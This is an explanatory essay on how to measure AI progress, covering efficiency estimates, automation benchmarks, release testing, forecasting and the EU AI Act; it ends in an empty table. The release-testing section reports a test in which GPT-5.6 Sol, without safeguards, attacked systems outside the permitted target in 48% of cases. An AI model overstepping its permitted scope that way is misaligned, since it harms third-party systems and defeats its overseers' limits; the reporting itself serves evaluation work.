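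Another bottleneck is outside the companies, because more finished software adds little value if people don't have the time or need to use it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not. However, total use wouldn't reflect an improvement to an app if people kept using it for the same number of hours.

Measuring only the stage that AI has sped up therefore overstates progress in the whole human-machine system. Demirer told MIT Sloan that organisations should look at where people spend too much time and see how AI could help there. At the company that He and colleagues studied, that would increasingly mean code review.

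### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

AI companies also use AI to develop new models, so the same bottlenecks could limit how quickly AI speeds up its own progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

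The two findings are compatible. Suppose the index measured shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly. If the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, which is less than double. Claude could also speed up the work that people lead, which would increase the gain, but supervising Claude takes time, which would reduce it.

The index also depends on judgments about who led each piece of work. Anthropic used its own models to make them, so an independent check would make the figure more convincing. And a rising share doesn't show how valuable the work is. Claude might lead many experiments that researchers would not have bothered to run without it, like the dashboards in the earlier example.

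Anthropic's staff surveys have a similar weakness. O'Reilly reports that in a late-2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, respondents put their productivity gain at 50%. METR suspects that people who answer such surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would have skipped without it. It recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers before the people doing the work.

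## Progress in ideas

Conceptual progress means new ideas and methods, as distinct from gains from more compute, data or labour. A rising benchmark score doesn't show conceptual progress, because a developer can raise it with known methods, such as training a larger model, buying more data or letting the model use more compute on each task. Even if Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, that share doesn't show whether the research produces new ideas.

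Ideas and compute are hard to separate, because compute also helps people find ideas. Brundage pointed out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in the same time, which speeds up their search for better algorithms. Researchers have tried to measure the ideas themselves by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result, re-testing published methods, analysing the literature, and asking experts what AI systems still lack.

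### The compute needed for a fixed result

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed falls by a factor F over T months, efficiency has doubled log₂ F times, so:

doubling time = T / log₂ F

An eightfold fall in two years is three halvings in 24 months, or one every 8 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

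In 2013 Katja Grace compared progress in algorithms and hardware in several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that she concluded gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. She considered these figures optimistic because problems with fast progress attract more attention.

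Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to image recognition. They trained networks until each matched the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer arithmetic operations than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. They estimated that efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have improved hardware by a factor of 11 over the same period.

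EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half as many operations in each pass. GoogLeNet, which came between the two, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but 11 times fewer passes, so it was about four times as efficient overall.

These factors depend on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted during training, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

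The method can't measure the contribution of an idea that first makes a result possible. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, but the 44-fold gain measures only the improvements made after it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, the Atari-playing program, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They think such breakthroughs probably account for more progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. A less efficient network can also end up more accurate. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy, but its final accuracy was higher.

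### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved about every 8 months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets this estimate beside two others, with halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The 7½-month figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose study of prices covers the cost of running finished models, not of training them, so neither figure independently confirms the first estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, but takes it from a 2024 study and adds no new measurement.

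Ho and colleagues used the latent capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With the central values of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is about 6.

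The parameter k could be estimated from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Because k is inside the exponential, small differences in it greatly change the estimated gain. LLaMA 2, with a k of 0.20, implies a 4-fold gain each year, and LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, implies a 20-fold gain. When the uncertainty in each estimate is included, the yearly gain ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold.

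The highest estimates measure catch-up, the fall in the training compute needed to match what someone else has already achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that, when released, had reached that level with the least training compute. The median line implied a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and an average with weights chosen by judgment implied 60-fold.

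Developers who are behind can catch up quickly without any idea that would help the leaders. One way is distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT was trained on.

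Ho's best guess is a 10-fold gain each year, counting all stages of training, though he warns that it might change from one day to the next. He also shows how badly extrapolating from a few models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million.

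| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | 16 months | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | Performance after pretraining | 3× | 8 months | 1.5–64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price study | Benchmark score of a finished model | 3× | 7½ months | Not given |
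| Ho and colleagues | Latent capability score | 6× | 4.6 months | 1–50× |
| Anson Ho, personal best guess | Capability, counting all training | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–50× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Capability that others had already reached | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2–200× for the next year |

The range for the 2024 study comes from updated data but may still be too narrow, because the study assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given date. Ho, who worked on the study, reports a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The table supports the claim that efficiency has improved severalfold a year, but it doesn't justify choosing one of the figures or treating the larger numbers in the lower rows as evidence that progress has sped up.

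### One idea at different scales

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of two designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one piece at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates the pieces of a passage directly to one another.

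The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The gap grows because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that the error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, is proportional to C^−0.075 for an old method and C^−0.10 for a new one, where C is compute. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same error is then proportional to C^(1 − 0.075/0.10) = C^0.25, where C is the old method's compute. If that factor is 10 when the old method uses 10¹⁶ operations, it is 100 at 10²⁰ and 1,000 at 10²⁴. A chart of the largest models would therefore show efficiency rising each year as compute grew, even if no further methods had been invented.

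Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depended on scale, a correction to how developers split a fixed budget between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan recommended too little text for large budgets. DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier recommendation made little difference in small training runs but more in large ones.

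The researchers extended their results to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7× |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two account for 88% of the total. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes together might give a factor of just 20. A university group with a small budget has therefore gained much less from the same ideas than a large company has.

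The measured rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. As budgets grow, the efficiency of a series of such models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers. A statement about algorithmic efficiency therefore needs to name both the scale and the older method.

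The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but its 2023 estimates are for runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect and judged it negligible. But that study relied on historical models, whose compute budgets grew as their methods improved, so the two causes are hard to separate. The newer experiments varied compute directly, so they are better evidence that the effect exists, though weaker evidence about its size in the largest models.

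It is also unclear why the effect exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with this formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 20 doubles capability from 1,000 to 2,000. If T is 5, the same improvement leaves capability at 25. If capability worked this way, better algorithms would soon stop helping if compute stopped growing. But the same work suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large compute budgets because those budgets were growing. If so, they might find algorithms that work well at a fixed budget once they had a reason to look for them.

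### How much research each gain takes

The rate of improvement can stay steady while the return on research falls. Hernandez and Brown quote economists who found that the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares AI progress with research effort, as Brundage had suggested. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth into one of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, and divides it by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 log points or about 2.4-fold:

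return on research = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

A return of 1.07 means that doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If the return is above 1, AI systems that do research could improve their own efficiency fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more hardware or people, provided they also learned new research tasks quickly enough.

The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data don't show which side of the threshold the field is on. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether such an acceleration occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, that omission makes an acceleration look easier than it would be.

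### Re-testing published improvements

Efficiency trends combine the effects of many ideas. Researchers can find out what one idea contributes by repeating published comparisons under equal conditions. Equal conditions matter because the inventors of a method usually choose what to compare it with, and they may tune their own method more carefully than the old one.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared methods that train a network to recognise which images are similar. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of much older methods. Under equal conditions, the improvements were marginal at best.

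*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang, 2025) re-tested ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Earlier work had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. When all ten were carefully tuned, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. The benefit of an idea can therefore shrink as well as grow as models get larger.

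Muon was one of the new optimisers. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) cites its growing use, along with new model designs from DeepSeek and Google, as a sign that better algorithms were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024. The re-test suggests that Muon's contribution to the largest models could be small.

Combining separately measured gains can also overstate progress. Gundlach and colleagues measured the improvements in their small models one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold. Two changes may solve the same problem, such as unstable training, which leaves less for the second to improve.

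*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) re-tested whole training recipes. The researchers chose one public recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. At their largest budget, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han report an improvement of 1.57 times a year when both text and recipe change, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. They also found that the sum of a text effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. This is compatible with the smaller combined gain, because effects that add in scores need not multiply in compute.

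Better training text can come from new ideas. The 2019 collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were filtering much larger collections with classifiers trained to predict which text would improve a model. A new filter like this is conceptual progress, but paying experts to write more examples is not. Efficiency figures usually combine the effects of both.

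The result could also differ for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Patel and Han think new designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison of small models misses most of that benefit. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because the benchmark consisted mostly of general multiple-choice questions in English.

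Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that the remaining gain is only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. This is well below most estimates in the earlier table, which also count gains from better data or larger scale.

### Searching the literature for new ideas

Re-testing every paper would take too much compute, so researchers have also looked for signs of novelty in the papers themselves. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 Stanford workshop where participants asked whether a metric could automatically separate research that proposes new ideas from research that extends existing methods.

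One system presented there, arXlive, compared the words in the abstracts of preprints (papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review). It used a standard weight for each word:

weight = frequency in the abstract × log(N / n)

N is the number of abstracts in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million abstracts, a word found in half of them gets a factor of ln 2 ≈ 0.7, and a word found in only 100 gets ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. The system then measured how much each abstract's weights differed from those of the 1,000 abstracts most like it.

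This score measures unusual language, which is only loosely related to new ideas. An old method with a new name could score highly. Chinchilla's correction might score poorly because it concerned familiar quantities in a familiar design, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was worth more in 2023 than all the smaller changes they counted.

Another project at the workshop, Microsoft Academic Graph, used a measure called saliency, which works like a search engine's ranking of web pages and estimates how likely people are to regard a paper as important. The project's developers said that how well it works was still a research question. Importance also differs from novelty, because a useful dataset or a clear survey can be important without containing a new method, and a paper needs time to gather citations.

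A convincing novelty score would have to identify, at the time of publication, the methods that later prove effective in controlled re-tests. Mishra and colleagues report neither of these two measures passing such a test. The workshop's participants also doubted that extensions deserve less credit, and agreed that marginal improvements are often important contributions.

### When a weaker method is an advance

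At the same workshop, Lars Kotthoff distinguished research that generates new ideas from research that offers complementary approaches, which are methods that are useful alongside existing ones. A complementary method can be valuable even if its own score is low, as a hypothetical example with ten problems shows.

| Method | Problems it solves | Score | New problems solved, compared with the old method |
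|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 to 8 | 8 | – |
| Method B | 1 to 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Method C | 8 to 10 | 3 | 2 |

Method B sets the record. Method C scores only 3, but it adds more to what the field can do.

The credit depends on which method comes first. C adds only problem 10 if B is already known, and B adds nothing if C is already known. Averaging over the two orders gives B half a problem and C one and a half, which add up to the two problems the field gained.

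A method can also be behind only because nobody has tried it with enough compute. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁶ operations and its relative efficiency grows as C^0.25, as in the earlier example. At 10²⁰ operations it is five times as efficient as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers who can run only small tests may reject such methods. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and bad at large scale.

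This is a reason to keep several lines of research going, and it is also why Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give credit to unusual methods slightly below the Pareto front. But supporters of a weaker method should still be able to name a problem that it solves and its rivals don't, or show that its results improve faster than theirs as compute increases.

### Expert maps of missing capabilities

The first three approaches look back at past ideas. Experts can instead list what AI systems still can't do and track which items disappear from the list. In 2015, Brundage found roadmaps for robotics with milestones 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, which often seemed to rest on intuition. He knew of no detailed equivalent for AI.

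Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Experts name the capabilities that they think AI needs to reach some larger goal, then map how these capabilities depend on one another. A capability that many others depend on is a "canary", because progress on it is an early warning of further progress. For example, if planning and scientific research both required better memory, a breakthrough in memory could signal coming progress in both. The method relies on experts judging these dependencies correctly.

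The 2019 Stanford workshop produced several informal lists of missing capabilities, and some items can be compared with later results. Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins University wanted systems that learn through exploration and work closely with people. GPT-6 Astra can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them, as its ARC-AGI-3 scores show. AI systems have done less well at working with people. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people using generative AI still did worse on average than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

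Christopher Potts of Stanford asked whether a system can tell when it should not make a prediction. Progress on this is hard to judge because, in 2026, Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

A missing capability can also appear without the new idea experts thought it required. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed only the harness. A map of capabilities would show the same improvement in learning from experience whether it came from a new training method or a harness setting.

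Slow progress is just as ambiguous. Bernard Ghanem told the workshop that yearly gains in recognising human activities in video were shrinking, and concluded that the field needed new approaches. But he also said the work was expensive enough to limit how many people could do it. A shortage of compute or researchers could have caused the slowdown instead.

### Ideas that companies keep to themselves

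All four approaches become less reliable when the leading companies don't publish their methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and training compute, but in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 the company withheld both, along with the training method and details of the data.

Ho considers the shortage of good data the biggest reason efficiency estimates are so uncertain. The shortage is worst for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, but too little information about post-training compute is public to estimate a yearly trend.

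Researchers therefore rely on public data. Patel and Han used public recipes and text, and Tadepalli based his preferred estimate of efficiency growth on the prices of a few open models. He also wanted to use Anthropic's catalogue of its research work, which has 378 task categories, but the company published only overall shares.

Secrecy can distort estimates of when progress happened as well as how much occurred. If a company develops a better method in one year and its rivals discover or copy it two years later, estimates based on public models will date the gain to the later year. A search of the literature would also date the method too late, or miss it entirely if nobody ever published it.

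Companies could release more useful measurements without explaining how their methods work. Hernandez and Brown recommended that researchers publish learning curves, which show performance at each amount of training compute, along with the total compute used. Comparing the curves for an old and a new method on the same test would show how much compute the new one saves and whether the saving grows with scale.

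## Choosing the level to fit the purpose

Brundage argued that the purpose of a measurement should determine its level. Learning curves would help a researcher judge whether a method has improved, but they wouldn't help an office manager decide whether to replace freelancers with an AI agent. Brundage gave no step-by-step method for choosing the level, and people often use a published number for purposes its creators didn't intend.

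### From a decision to a test

Getting from a purpose to a test takes six steps. Suppose an architecture office pays freelancers $200 per floor plan and is considering using an AI agent instead.

1. State the decision. The office has to decide who will draw its next 50 floor plans, which is a much narrower question than how good AI is at architecture.
2. Identify who or what will act. An agent will draw each plan, and an architect will write the instructions and check the result.
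3. Draw the boundary of the test around everyone and everything that acts. The office needs to measure a human-machine system, because a test of the agent alone would leave out the architect's time.
4. Set the budget that this system would have. A plan that costs $1,000 to produce is no use to the office, however accurate it is.
5. Choose how to combine the tasks. The office could weight each plan by its fee and count dangerous mistakes, such as a missing supporting wall, separately.
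6. Choose the comparison. The agent has to do better than the freelancers, whose plans the architect also has to check.

How an agent's cost compares with a human's can depend heavily on how the human cost is measured. ARC Prize paid the people who set its human baseline about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. An employer would compare an agent's cost with the first figure, while a scientist studying the energy efficiency of brains and computers would need the second.

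### Automating a job

To find out whether AI could take over a job, testers need to give it whole pieces of work, because the abilities a job requires may be hard to combine, as in Brundage's customer-service example. Two benchmarks from October 2025 partly meet this need.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations that account for the most pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and takes an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's output with a professional's without knowing which is which.

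*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete projects, such as animations, product designs and architectural drawings, most of them past freelance jobs. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. On average, a project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

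One model can score very differently on the two. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the same model an automation rate of 6.3%. The highest automation rate had reached 41.3% by 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article.

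| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, Manus |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 41.3% |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the lower scores on the Remote Labor Index to its longer projects and to AI's weakness with images and other media. The weakness with media is probably more important, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer.

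Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could do. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve teamwork or discussion with the client. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI replaces whole professions.

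An employer also has to count the time people spend on instructions and checking, as with the analyst's report, and on redoing failed tasks. Suppose an expert needs 7 hours for a task, 3 hours to write instructions for the AI and 1 hour to check its attempt, and has to redo the 15% of tasks it fails. The average time is then 3 + 1 + 0.15 × 7 = 5.05 hours. GDPval supplies the full instructions, so an estimate based on its tasks alone would leave out the 3 hours and give 2.05 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse with less context.

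Rare failures can outweigh a high success rate. Brundage pointed out that companies may reject a system that beats people in almost every case but fails catastrophically in the rest. For example, if an agent saves $10 on each of 99 cases and causes a $2,000 loss on the hundredth, it loses $1,010 overall despite succeeding 99% of the time.

Brundage also wanted automation forecasts to consider demand, meaning which AI services customers will accept and at what price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, although at the end of the study period the best agents could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients may have used AI for parts of a project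 or done more of the work themselves, but the fall could also have other causes. Demand can also grow. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork, reports larger budgets for AI-related projects, a message that benefits both companies.

### Releasing a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what a determined person could do with it. That person might spend more than a normal user, build a better harness or find a way around the safeguards, so testers should try hard to elicit the model's best performance. If they succeed at a dangerous task, they know it is possible, but even the strongest test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because testers may have missed a method that works.

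OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the company ran without the released product's safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses advanced requests of this kind. The score indicates how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards fail, and the refusals limit what ordinary users can do with it. A developer also has to test how easily someone could defeat the safeguards.

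Because Astra might have learned about the older flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much the training data helped.

An average over subjects would mislead for this decision, because one dangerous ability may be enough to cause serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates each risk separately. The company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in improving AI itself, and chose safeguards to match each model's abilities.

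Ability tests don't measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible security tasks and checked whether they attacked anything outside the permitted target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The developer designed this test itself, and Astra's score of zero applies only to the situations tested.

Some dangers also depend on what people can do with a model's advice. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A test of the models' biological knowledge could not have shown this, because it would have left out the practical work.

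The result is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Only 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models might have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The group with AI also did better on four of the five separate tasks, though chance could explain this.

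The trial used models from mid-2025 and people with little experience, so it cannot establish that newer models are safe or that trained biologists would gain nothing from them. A developer would need new trials for both questions, and the results might arrive after the planned release date.

### Forecasting

A forecast needs a series of comparable results, because a change in the test can look like a change in AI. Brundage's review of the forecasting literature found that numerical forecasts usually do better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones.

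The Intelligence Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, illustrates the problem. In early September 2026, OpenAI published scores from version 4.1.1, and a few days later Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores from a newer version.

| | Version 4.1.1 | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |

A chart that combined Sol's old score with Astra's new one would show a decline of 8 points, although Astra is ahead of Sol in both versions. Astra's lead is 0.3 points in one version and 6 in the other, so the estimated rate of progress depends on the set of tests even if the forecaster never mixes versions.

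The GDPval series has a similar break. OpenAI left GDPval out of its main results for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal successor, GDPval v2. Adding that gain to GPT-5.5's 84.9% on the original GDPval would be invalid because the two versions use different tasks.

Changes to the harness and budget affect scores on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work. The spending limit per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Fable 5's record of 15.8% therefore reflects these changes as well as a better model.

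Testers can separate the two effects by running an old model under the new conditions. Suppose the old model originally scored 4%, and with the new harness and budget it scores 6% and a new model scores 15%. The new conditions raise the score 1.5-fold and the new model raises it a further 2.5-fold, for an overall gain of 3.75-fold. This calculation assumes both models benefit equally from the new conditions, which is often untrue.

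Someone forecasting what a buyer will be able to get could each year test the best agent available for $50 per project, keeping that rule constant while the agents and harnesses change. Forecasting the models' own progress, however, requires one fixed harness.

Even a consistent series can mislead. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the best Remote Labor Index score doubles every three months. At that rate, the best score would rise from 41.3% to over 100% in less than four months. Recent progress has also been uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 raised the record only from 15.8% to 17.9%, but Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

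*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of such jumps in more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Progress may be smoother on text tasks than on complete multimedia projects, so a forecast for one kind of work should not rely on the pattern found in the other.

### Writing a law

A law also has to specify where responsibility begins and ends. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is a working product that takes in information and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

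Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model and company B uses it in software that ranks job applicants. Company A has to document the model, give B the information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act treats software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk, so B must manage the risks, keep technical records, make it possible for people to oversee the software, and ensure that it is accurate and robust enough for its intended use. Employers who use the software must assign competent people to oversee it. The Act phases in these duties over several years. Company A's benchmark scores can't show that B has met its duties, because B's instructions, data and software also affect how the system ranks applicants.

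If a general-purpose model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, company A also has to test it against attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute is a convenient measure for a law because a company can estimate it before release and a regulator can check the calculation. A capability score would depend on the tester's harness, budget and effort. But compute becomes less informative about capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that would once have needed 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3 × 10²³ two years later. The European Commission can therefore change the threshold and classify smaller models as systemic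 risks. The criteria it can use include benchmark results, autonomy and the tools a model can use.

### Understanding how AI learns

A researcher who wants to explain what a model can do has a reason to use a minimal interface. If a harness contains a route-finding program, success in a maze may show only that the program works. But a single minimal test isn't enough, because the model may fail when a feature it normally relies on is missing. The researcher can add features one at a time and see which of them change the result. The difference between the results from ARC Prize's two harnesses is therefore more informative than either result alone.

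Measuring learning also requires more than a completion score. One agent might solve an unfamiliar game in 60 actions and another in 600. Both would get the same completion score, but the first needed much less experience. Money and tokens don't measure that experience, because an agent can think at length before each action.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. But Astra, run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concluded that once leading models understand a game, they generally act about as efficiently as people. A test that recorded only completed games could not have shown that the expectation was wrong.

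Artificial Analysis applies a similar idea to a simulated robot. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Success in the new scenes is better evidence of learning than success in the practice scenes, where the model could reuse a solution that works nowhere else.

### Five purposes compared

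| Purpose | Level | Unit | Budget | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
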